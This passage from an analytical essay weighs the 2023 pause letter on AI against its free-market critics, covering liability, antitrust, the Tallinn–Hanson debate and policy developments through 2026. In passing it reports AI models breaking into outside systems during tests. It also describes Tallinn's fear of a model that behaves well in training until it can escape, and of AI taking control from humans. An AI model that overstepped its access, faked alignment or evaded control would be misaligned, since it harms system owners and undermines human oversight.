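- consumer-protection rules;
- the power of government agencies to recall defective products;
- specific rules for particular industries.

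People could enforce these laws in court, and judges and agencies could develop new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". The essay also pointed to voluntary standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had published a framework for managing AI risk in January 2023 after several years of consultation, and engineering bodies were working on guardrails for particular sectors.

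Thierer was developing this programme in three R Street Institute studies, which he listed on Technology Liberation Front. The first, *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, came out in March 2023. He planned a second on flexible governance for April, and a third on existential risk and global governance for late May or early June. He argued that decentralised governance could make AI safe without "crushing top-down bans or unworkable 'pauses'". Andreessen relied more on criminal law. He said that every proposed bad use of AI he knew of was already illegal, and he wanted governments and companies to use AI to defend against criminals and terrorists.

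FLI had asked for liability for AI-caused harm as well, so the two sides disagreed less about courts than about whether courts were enough. Most of the laws on the AEI list deal with harms the letter barely mentioned, such as discrimination and defective products. They cover FLI's own worries unevenly:

| FLI's worry | What the critics offered | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and untruth | Consumer-protection law; digital signatures to identify genuine videos | Covers fraud and false advertising, but American law protects most political falsehoods |
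| Loss of jobs | Economic growth, which Andreessen expected to create more and better-paid work | No general law stops an employer from replacing workers with software |
| Loss of control over AI | Recalls, lawsuits and voluntary standards | Works if the accident leaves someone to sue and the company can withdraw the product |
| AI that replaces humanity | Andreessen dismissed the idea as a "category error" | Nothing on the list would apply in time |

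Criminal law has a gap when no person intends the crime. When Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, the company had not meant to attack anyone, and American hacking law generally punishes people who knowingly enter a computer without permission. The systems' owners could still have sued for their losses, which is a reasonable remedy for damage of that size. Such cases are the best argument for Thierer's approach.

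### A harm that nobody survives

Liability prevents harm by making a company expect to pay for it, but no company can pay more than it owns:

expected payment = probability of the harm × (damages or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a step with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, and that courts award $10 million for each death.

| Deaths in the disaster | Expected harm | What the company expects to pay |
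|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 million | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Everyone | $80 trillion | Nothing |

The company has the right incentive to be careful in the first case, but in the second it expects to pay for only one percent of the harm. No court would exist after an extinction, so liability gives the company no reason to prevent it.

The company's managers would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful even without a law, but each would bear only a tiny part of the total loss while keeping a large part of the profit from going ahead. They may also believe that a rival will take the same risk if they don't.

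Lawyers and economists have looked for ways to make a company pay before a disaster. Hanson was willing to require insurance, though an insurer, like the company, couldn't pay damages after the end of the world. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company had risked a catastrophe. This could work if smaller accidents come first, as Bailey's trial and error also requires. To prevent a disaster that comes without warning, a government has to act before training or release, whether through a pause, an inspection or a required test.

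### Who decides now

FLI's letter already contained its main reply to worries about power, a warning against leaving decisions about humanity's future to "unelected tech leaders". On this view, a few executives hold the power with or without a pause. A libertarian can answer that customers and competitors restrain those executives, since a company that makes a bad product loses money. But that restraint is weak when the product endangers people who didn't buy it.

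FLI's remedy was not very democratic either. The letter first asked the same executives to stop voluntarily, and it called for laboratories and independent experts, also unelected, to write the safety protocols. The government moratorium would have given elected politicians the most control, but libertarians feared that part of the letter most.

Mowshowitz shared much of that fear. On TheZvi he granted that the measures needed to enforce a lasting halt would be "extreme dystopian nightmares" and would "lock in current winners". Andreessen likewise thought suppressing AI would require a world government that monitored every computer. Mowshowitz also agreed that regulation usually stifles innovation, but thought that might be what was needed against an existential risk. He expected a regulator to exist regardless of the letter. If he was right, the critics' warning about regulatory capture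 was also a reason to help design that regulator well, because refusing to take part would have left the design to the companies they distrusted.

### The cartel argument in 2025 and 2026

Thierer later favoured a different moratorium. In May 2025 he told a House subcommittee that Congress should temporarily stop the states from passing their own AI laws, so that companies would not face fifty sets of rules. He argued that a patchwork of laws hurts small companies most. The House approved a ten-year version of the moratorium, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Public-choice reasoning also applies to this proposal, because the AI industry had lobbied for it.

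Andreessen's firm has kept to his position. McCune wrote in September 2025 that regulation should cover the use of AI, not its development, and that regulators should have to show why a rule is necessary. He did not discuss a pause, but his principle would rule out any halt to training. In January 2026 a16z reissued a podcast from June 2023, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, in which Andreessen argues that open markets should shape AI's future. In a later discussion summarised in a16z's *American Dynamism*, he names regulation and policy among the biggest barriers to progress.

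American officials have gained a modest role in reviewing AI models. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes a Trump administration executive order that has agencies use a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of confidential access before they share a model with other trusted partners. Supporters of market-led AI were pleased that the scheme was voluntary and that the administration had cut the review period from 90 days. A public-choice economist would still worry about the secrecy, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the test evenly.

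The leading companies moved much closer to Andreessen's description in September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed slower development. News of an antitrust lawsuit followed nine days later. The suit claims that the four companies coordinated the slowdown and may have harmed their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

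The accusation is economically plausible, because companies that agree to delay their next models can save the cost of building them while customers keep paying for the old ones. Eric Schmidt's 2023 proposal that the industry agree on its own guardrails carried the same risk. But the four companies could not exploit a slowdown for long while Chinese rivals offered models only a few months behind theirs.

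The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to pause, because companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. If they did agree, good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The laboratories would be safer from such lawsuits if Congress ordered the pause or exempted them from antitrust law, but the pause would then depend on the government power that the libertarian critics most wanted to avoid.

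## How the organisers defended the letter, and what came of it

Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded FLI and helped to organise the letter, had built his career in the kind of business that libertarians usually defend. He helped engineer the file-sharing program Kazaa and the internet telephone service Skype, and had invested in nearly 180 start-ups. In May 2023 he debated the pause with Hanson on a livestream that Zach Weissmueller hosted for Reason. According to Reason's *Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson*, Hanson's view is that much of the anxiety about AI is a general "future fear" that could hold back progress of great benefit to humanity. Both men had explained their reasons at length in April, Tallinn in a podcast interview and Hanson on his blog.

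### An investor's case for a pause

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, Tallinn pointed out that chimpanzees have no say in the planet's future because humans are more capable. He expected AI to surpass humans and take control from them in the same way. He said it would need to be very competent to do this, but not conscious.

He also worried about how companies make these systems. In the 1980s, engineers wrote the rules of an "expert system" by hand and could read them afterwards. Companies now train a large language model on enormous amounts of data and find out later what it can do, an approach Tallinn called "summon and tame". Training selects for behaviour, which many different motives can produce, so good behaviour in training doesn't show what the model will do in a new situation. The case that scared him most was a model that realises it is in training and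 behaves as its trainers want until it can escape.

Tallinn put the risk of a disaster that ends all life at between 1 and 50 percent for each new generation of models, by which he meant a tenfold increase in training compute. He took 7 percent as a middle figure, the geometric mean of the two, and said that after five or six more generations humanity would be more likely dead than not. His arithmetic is off. If the risk per generation is p, the chance of surviving n generations is (1 − p)^n, which gives:

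| Risk per generation | Chance of disaster within six generations | Generations until disaster is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 69 |
| 7% | 35% | 10 |
| 50% | 98% | 2 |

Tallinn's conclusion would need a risk of about 11 to 13 percent per generation. A 35 percent chance of extinction would still be an excellent reason to stop, but he did not derive his range from anything, and its two ends imply very different levels of danger. His way of counting generations has also held up poorly. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so by his count they are less than one generation beyond it, though they are far more capable.

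Tallinn had tried to deal with the danger as an investor before he asked anyone to stop. He bought shares in DeepMind and later in Anthropic to have a voice there, and kept his stakes small to avoid speeding the companies up. He told founders he would back them if they felt uneasy about a contract, since he was investing his own money and had nobody else to satisfy. By 2023 he no longer thought that careful owners and managers were enough. According to press reports, Anthropic was telling investors it would spend a billion dollars on training one model, and that companies that fell behind in 2025 and 2026 might never catch up. Tallinn, an observer on Anthropic's board, would not say whether the reports were accurate. If they were, he said, they were strong evidence of a race "that is going to get us killed".

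Free-market economists accept an argument of this form for pollution. In most markets a careless company loses its own money and customers, but a factory that poisons a river harms people who never dealt with it, and a cleaner rival has higher costs. Tallinn thought that AI laboratories were in the same position, except that they could harm everyone alive. Hanson also accepted the principle and was willing to extend liability to cover harm to outsiders, but he denied that the harm Tallinn feared was likely enough to justify a pause.

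### Why the letter had a date

FLI's leaders discussed the idea of a letter on a call on 21 March 2023, one day before the letter's date. Tallinn conceded that several weeks of work would have made it much better. The haste helps explain gaps such as the missing definition of power, which also bothered some signatories. Marcus raised the problem on the day he signed.

Tallinn wanted the letter to create what game theorists call common knowledge. Many people, including some inside the AI labs, were privately worried, but each might have assumed that few others were. They would all learn from a public list of names that others shared the worry, and that those others knew it was shared. Tens of thousands of signatures arrived within days, which surprised him and caused technical problems for FLI.

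He also wanted the laboratories to commit to a time. He thought their leaders had said many sensible things about the need for caution and coordination but had always left out when these should begin, so FLI asked, "how about now?"

The length of the pause appeared in some drafts of the letter and not in others. It was finally kept because of what people would learn if the proposal failed. If FLI had asked for an indefinite pause and the laboratories had refused, anyone could have said that the laboratories would have agreed to six months. Refusing six months would leave no such excuse, while a successful pause would give people confidence that stopping was possible. This answers Andrew Ng's complaint that six months is a tiny part of a fifty-year project better than FLI's official reply does, because even a short test can be useful.

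But Tallinn's interview with Nathan Labenz also gave the critics some reason for their suspicion that six months was only a beginning. Labenz asked him twice what would make him comfortable with ending the pause. Tallinn hoped that people would learn from living with AI for another six months, that researchers would better understand how models work inside, and that laboratories would find ways to test a model at each stage of training. He said the risk did not have to be zero, since a comet might hit the Earth anyway. He did not say how low it had to be, so he left Cowen and Aaronson's question about resuming unanswered.

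In 2026, Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu that FLI had set a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. That fits his earlier account of the letter as a test, but it makes the failure sound more expected than it was. In April 2023 he thought the letter might bring about a pause, with "double digit uncertainties both ways".

### Hanson on the fear of the future

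Hanson had spent four decades among futurists and their audiences. He had noticed that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in detail, and then become deeply uncomfortable. In Overcoming Bias' *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, he argued that they would have nearly as much to fear from their own descendants. He made three assumptions:

1. Human cultures can take very different forms.
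2. Over the past 100,000 years, they have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy.
3. That pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.

At fifty times today's pace of change, someone with thirty years left to live would see 1,500 years' worth. The younger people around them would have strange values and far more power. These younger people would be "unaligned" in the same sense as the AI that people feared, even if nobody built such an AI.

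Hanson compared this future with foom, the scenario in which a single AI suddenly improves itself and kills everyone. He saw three main differences. The AI would be made of metal and mathematics instead of flesh, the change would come much faster, and a lone AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubted that the material could matter so much, and he thought the speed was implausible.

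The rest of Hanson's argument was about politics. People have always feared change, he wrote, and would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, so progress depended partly on their ignorance. He thought nuclear energy had suffered because the public believed it could see the nuclear future vividly and "basically voted no". ChatGPT had now given people an unusually clear view of another future, and he feared that they would stop AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress halted. On another podcast that year, the hosts introduced him as more worried about the regulation of AI than about AI, according to Podchaser's transcript.

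This explains well why many people would fear AI even if it were safe, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe, because people who fear every large change will fear the dangerous ones too. It also fits Tallinn poorly. He had helped build two technologies that disrupted whole industries, and he told Labenz that if humanity survived AI, the future could be "unfathomably better". One of Hanson's readers objected that it didn't fit him either. He wrote that he and his friends welcomed new technology in general but feared this one because humans had wiped out many less intelligent species. Another reader noted that Hanson had not highlighted an obvious difference between the two futures, which is that in one of them "all humans die".

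The claim that most of the changes people would have voted down turned out well has a further problem. A reader of a later post on Overcoming Bias pointed out that opponents who are right often win, and then the change never happens. The changes that people can look back on are mostly the ones that survived opposition, so they make opposition look more foolish than it was. Some harmful changes survived too, though, including asbestos and leaded petrol.

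### Where the two men differed

Hanson and Tallinn's largest factual disagreement was about how an advanced AI would acquire its values. Hanson thought of AIs as a new kind of descendant that would learn from the culture that produced them and drift away from it, as children do. Tallinn thought training picked a mind almost at random from all those that would behave as desired. Hanson asked his readers why they trusted human descendants so much more than AIs, and reported that they could not really explain it. One possible explanation is that human children inherit their parents' emotions and some of their culture, and few kill their parents even when they disagree strongly with them.

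They also disagreed about whether people could live alongside much more capable machines. Hanson hoped that older minds might retire and live off their investments, though he called this "far from assured". Tallinn doubted that people would keep anything to live on. In his interview with Hsu, he remarked that people do not trade with ants or rabbits, and he imagined an economy that gradually shifts from serving people to serving AI, until data centres outbid farms for land.

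An economist might answer that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specialising in what they are least bad at, provided the stronger party trades with them instead of taking what it wants. This is the theory of comparative advantage, and it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will gain enough to live on. If a machine can do a person's job for a dollar an hour, nobody will pay the person much more than that, which may not be enough to buy food. Hanson's retired humans would live off their savings, so they would depend on courts and police that still protected them.

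Hanson and Tallinn drew opposite lessons from nuclear technology. Hanson was thinking of the power stations that nobody built. Tallinn was thinking of weapons, which have spread to fewer countries than many people feared, and he credited decades of deliberate effort. Both can be right, since governments restricted weapons without banning reactors, but America's reactors show that a useful technology can suffer badly even without a ban.

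Some of the quarrel was about values, which evidence could not have settled. Hanson asked whether it could "really matter so much" if humanity's successors were machines. Tallinn thought it mattered enormously. He told Hsu that a well-known AI researcher had once advised him not to worry, because humans were a "disposable species". Tallinn guessed that 10 or 15 percent of people at the core of the big laboratories held similar views. Hanson did not call anyone disposable, but he did not regard replacement by machines as a special kind of loss.

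Hanson and Tallinn also differed over how much say the public should have. Hanson considered it dangerous to let people vote on the future after a vivid glimpse of it, while Tallinn has increasingly encouraged them to. For years Tallinn worked through academics and legislators, but he told Hsu that lobbying had made little progress with the current American administration, so he was trying to create popular demand for rules. A libertarian can defend Hanson by saying that people should choose technologies individually, as customers, rather than for everyone, as voters. That defence works for a product whose risks fall on its buyers, so it depends on whether AI is such a product.

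### No laboratory stopped

None of the leading laboratories announced the pause FLI had asked for. In September 2023, as the six months ended, FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, told the Guardian that he had not expected the companies to stop. He said many executives had privately wanted a pause but were caught in a "race to the bottom" in which no company could stop alone.

If Tegmark was right about the executives, each company would have preferred a joint halt and lacked only assurance that the others would stop too. Private remarks to a campaigner are weak evidence of this, because an executive loses nothing by agreeing with him. Tegmark's low expectations are hard to reconcile with Tallinn's double-digit odds, though the two co-founders may have disagreed.

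Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* judged that the organisers had failed to win a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, now placed his hopes in the British government's AI safety summit that November. He dismissed the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies as "not nearly up to the task". He also hoped that the United States would pass a law in 2024, but Congress passed no general AI law that year.

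Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter was "virtue signaling" and had lost its organisers the trust of the developers they needed to persuade. The developers were still willing to talk about the danger, however. On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Unlike FLI's letter, the statement did not ask them to do anything specific.

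### Whether the letter changed policy

Reason's *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?*, which announced the livestream, reported that "since the publication of the letter" the White House had summoned the heads of the leading AI companies and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had taken early steps towards a law. Axios later credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and also mentioned the White House commitments and foreign regulators' rush to act.

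Much of this would probably have happened without the letter. When it came out, ChatGPT had been available for only four months and GPT-4 for two weeks, so politicians already had plenty of reason to take up AI that spring. Several governments had started long before.

| Policy | Evidence that the letter mattered | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Call by twelve members of the European Parliament for a world summit on AI, April 2023 | They cited the letter and agreed with its core message, but not with its more alarming claims | They were already working on the EU's AI Act |
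| China's draft rules on generative AI, April 2023 | Timing only | Chinese rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023 |
| White House meeting in May 2023 and company commitments in July | Mostly timing | The White House published principles for AI in October 2022 |
| Political agreement on the EU's AI Act, December 2023 | Timing only | The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 |

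The best evidence that the letter had an effect comes from the European lawmakers, who said they were responding to it. But their request was for a meeting, and their own law was already on its way. It is more plausible that the letter changed what people were willing to say in public, since that was one of Tallinn's aims and the lab leaders' statement followed within ten weeks. Even so, nobody can separate the letter's influence from that of millions of people trying ChatGPT for themselves.

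Money and effort did not move the way FLI wanted. Tallinn estimated in 2026 that the world was spending about a trillion dollars a year on building AI and at most a billion on making it safe, though he admitted that the second number depended on what counts as safety work.

### From a pause to a ban

In October 2025 FLI published its statement on superintelligence, which called for an open-ended ban instead of a six-month pause. The ban would be lifted only with scientific consensus and public support.

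Requiring public support puts the future to a vote, which Hanson had warned against. Reason (2025) also still disagreed with FLI, arguing for faster AI in September, a few weeks before the statement appeared.

Dean Ball, who had worked at the Mercatus Center and then advised the Trump White House on AI, was one of the statement's sharpest critics. He considered the statement too vague to turn into policy. He also argued that nobody could prove superintelligence safe without building it somewhere, so a ban would end with governments running an approved project of their own. In his view, that would concentrate power far more than competition among companies does. Tegmark defended the ban against Ball in a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, who supports a pause. The motion, as Shapira gave it in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, repeated both of the statement's conditions.

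Tegmark has often compared regulating AI to approving new medicines. The comparison doesn't fully answer Ball, because drug companies test a product that already exists, whereas FLI fears that superintelligence could escape control as soon as someone builds it. Scientists might still reach a consensus by studying weaker systems or finding a theory that covers stronger ones. If they could do neither, the ban would never end. FLI would presumably accept that, but Ball would not.

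### A government stops a release

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to limit access to its most powerful models to US nationals, which shut out many of the company's own employees. No authority had issued such an order in 2023. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, suggested that the long-sought pause "may finally have happened", and noted that Anthropic had recently called for one.

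The order restricted the use of finished models but not the training of new ones, so it was nearly the reverse of FLI's proposal. According to *Fables return and fallout*, published by Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, it was the first government intervention to lead to the suspension of general access to a model. The restrictions on Fable were temporary.

In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira, the debate's host, called the reason for the order "boneheaded" but welcomed the order as proof that governments can pause AI. Tallinn had hoped a voluntary pause would prove this. The episode also supports the critics who had expected any government response to be clumsy, because a rule based on nationality does nothing to stop a careless American or an uncontrollable model.

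Tallinn found more encouragement in Anthropic's decision that spring to hold back its Mythos model from general release. No government had forced the decision, and he called it the first serious counterexample to his belief that the companies would not restrain themselves. He is an Anthropic shareholder, but he said he had played no direct part in the decision and that his influence had shrunk as the company grew.

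### OpenAI proposes limits

In 2023, Sam Altman complained that FLI's letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. On 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a call for laboratories to agree on limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up.

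Their reason resembles Tallinn's argument about chimpanzees. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

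| | FLI's letter, 2023 | FLI's statement, 2025 | OpenAI's proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would restrict | Training of models beyond GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | How far AI may surpass people |
| Who would act | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | Governments | Laboratories, by agreement |
| What would allow progress to resume or continue | Shared safety rules and confidence in good effects | Scientific consensus and public support | Evidence that safeguards work |
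| Duration | At least six months | No end date | Limits that change over time |

Altman still did not support FLI's pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and praises commercial competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Pro-progress writers could have endorsed that passage. The paper's proposed limits are harder for them to accept, because a developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before going further, and Bailey had objected to putting the burden of proof on developers. OpenAI would at least apply the test step by step, with a working model to study at each stage.

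Andreessen's warning about cartels also applies more strongly to the proposal than to the 2023 letter, because OpenAI is one of the leading AI companies and would help write the limits.

Among the economists who opposed the 2023 letter, Cowen changed his position the most. He signed the July 2026 call to prepare for AI's effects, but did not endorse a pause. Hanson published another post against a pause on Overcoming Bias that year. Some of his readers thought he now expected powerful AI much sooner than before, and asked why. He replied that he had not mentioned timescales in the post. A reader also quoted his remark that descendants killing their ancestors is "hardly something to expect", and objected that evolution is full of such cases. Hanson answered that to expect an event means to give it a chance above 50 percent.

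By that standard, Tallinn did not expect the next generation of models to kill everyone either, since his middle estimate of the risk was 7 percent. The two men could agree that disaster was unlikely with each new generation and still disagree about whether to build it.

Hanson asked for concrete reasons to treat AI as unusually dangerous, and cited the losses from blocking earlier technologies. Another reader replied that this evidence came from particular regions, where a country that stopped could be compared with others that carried on. During a worldwide pause no country would carry on, so nobody could measure what the world was losing by waiting.
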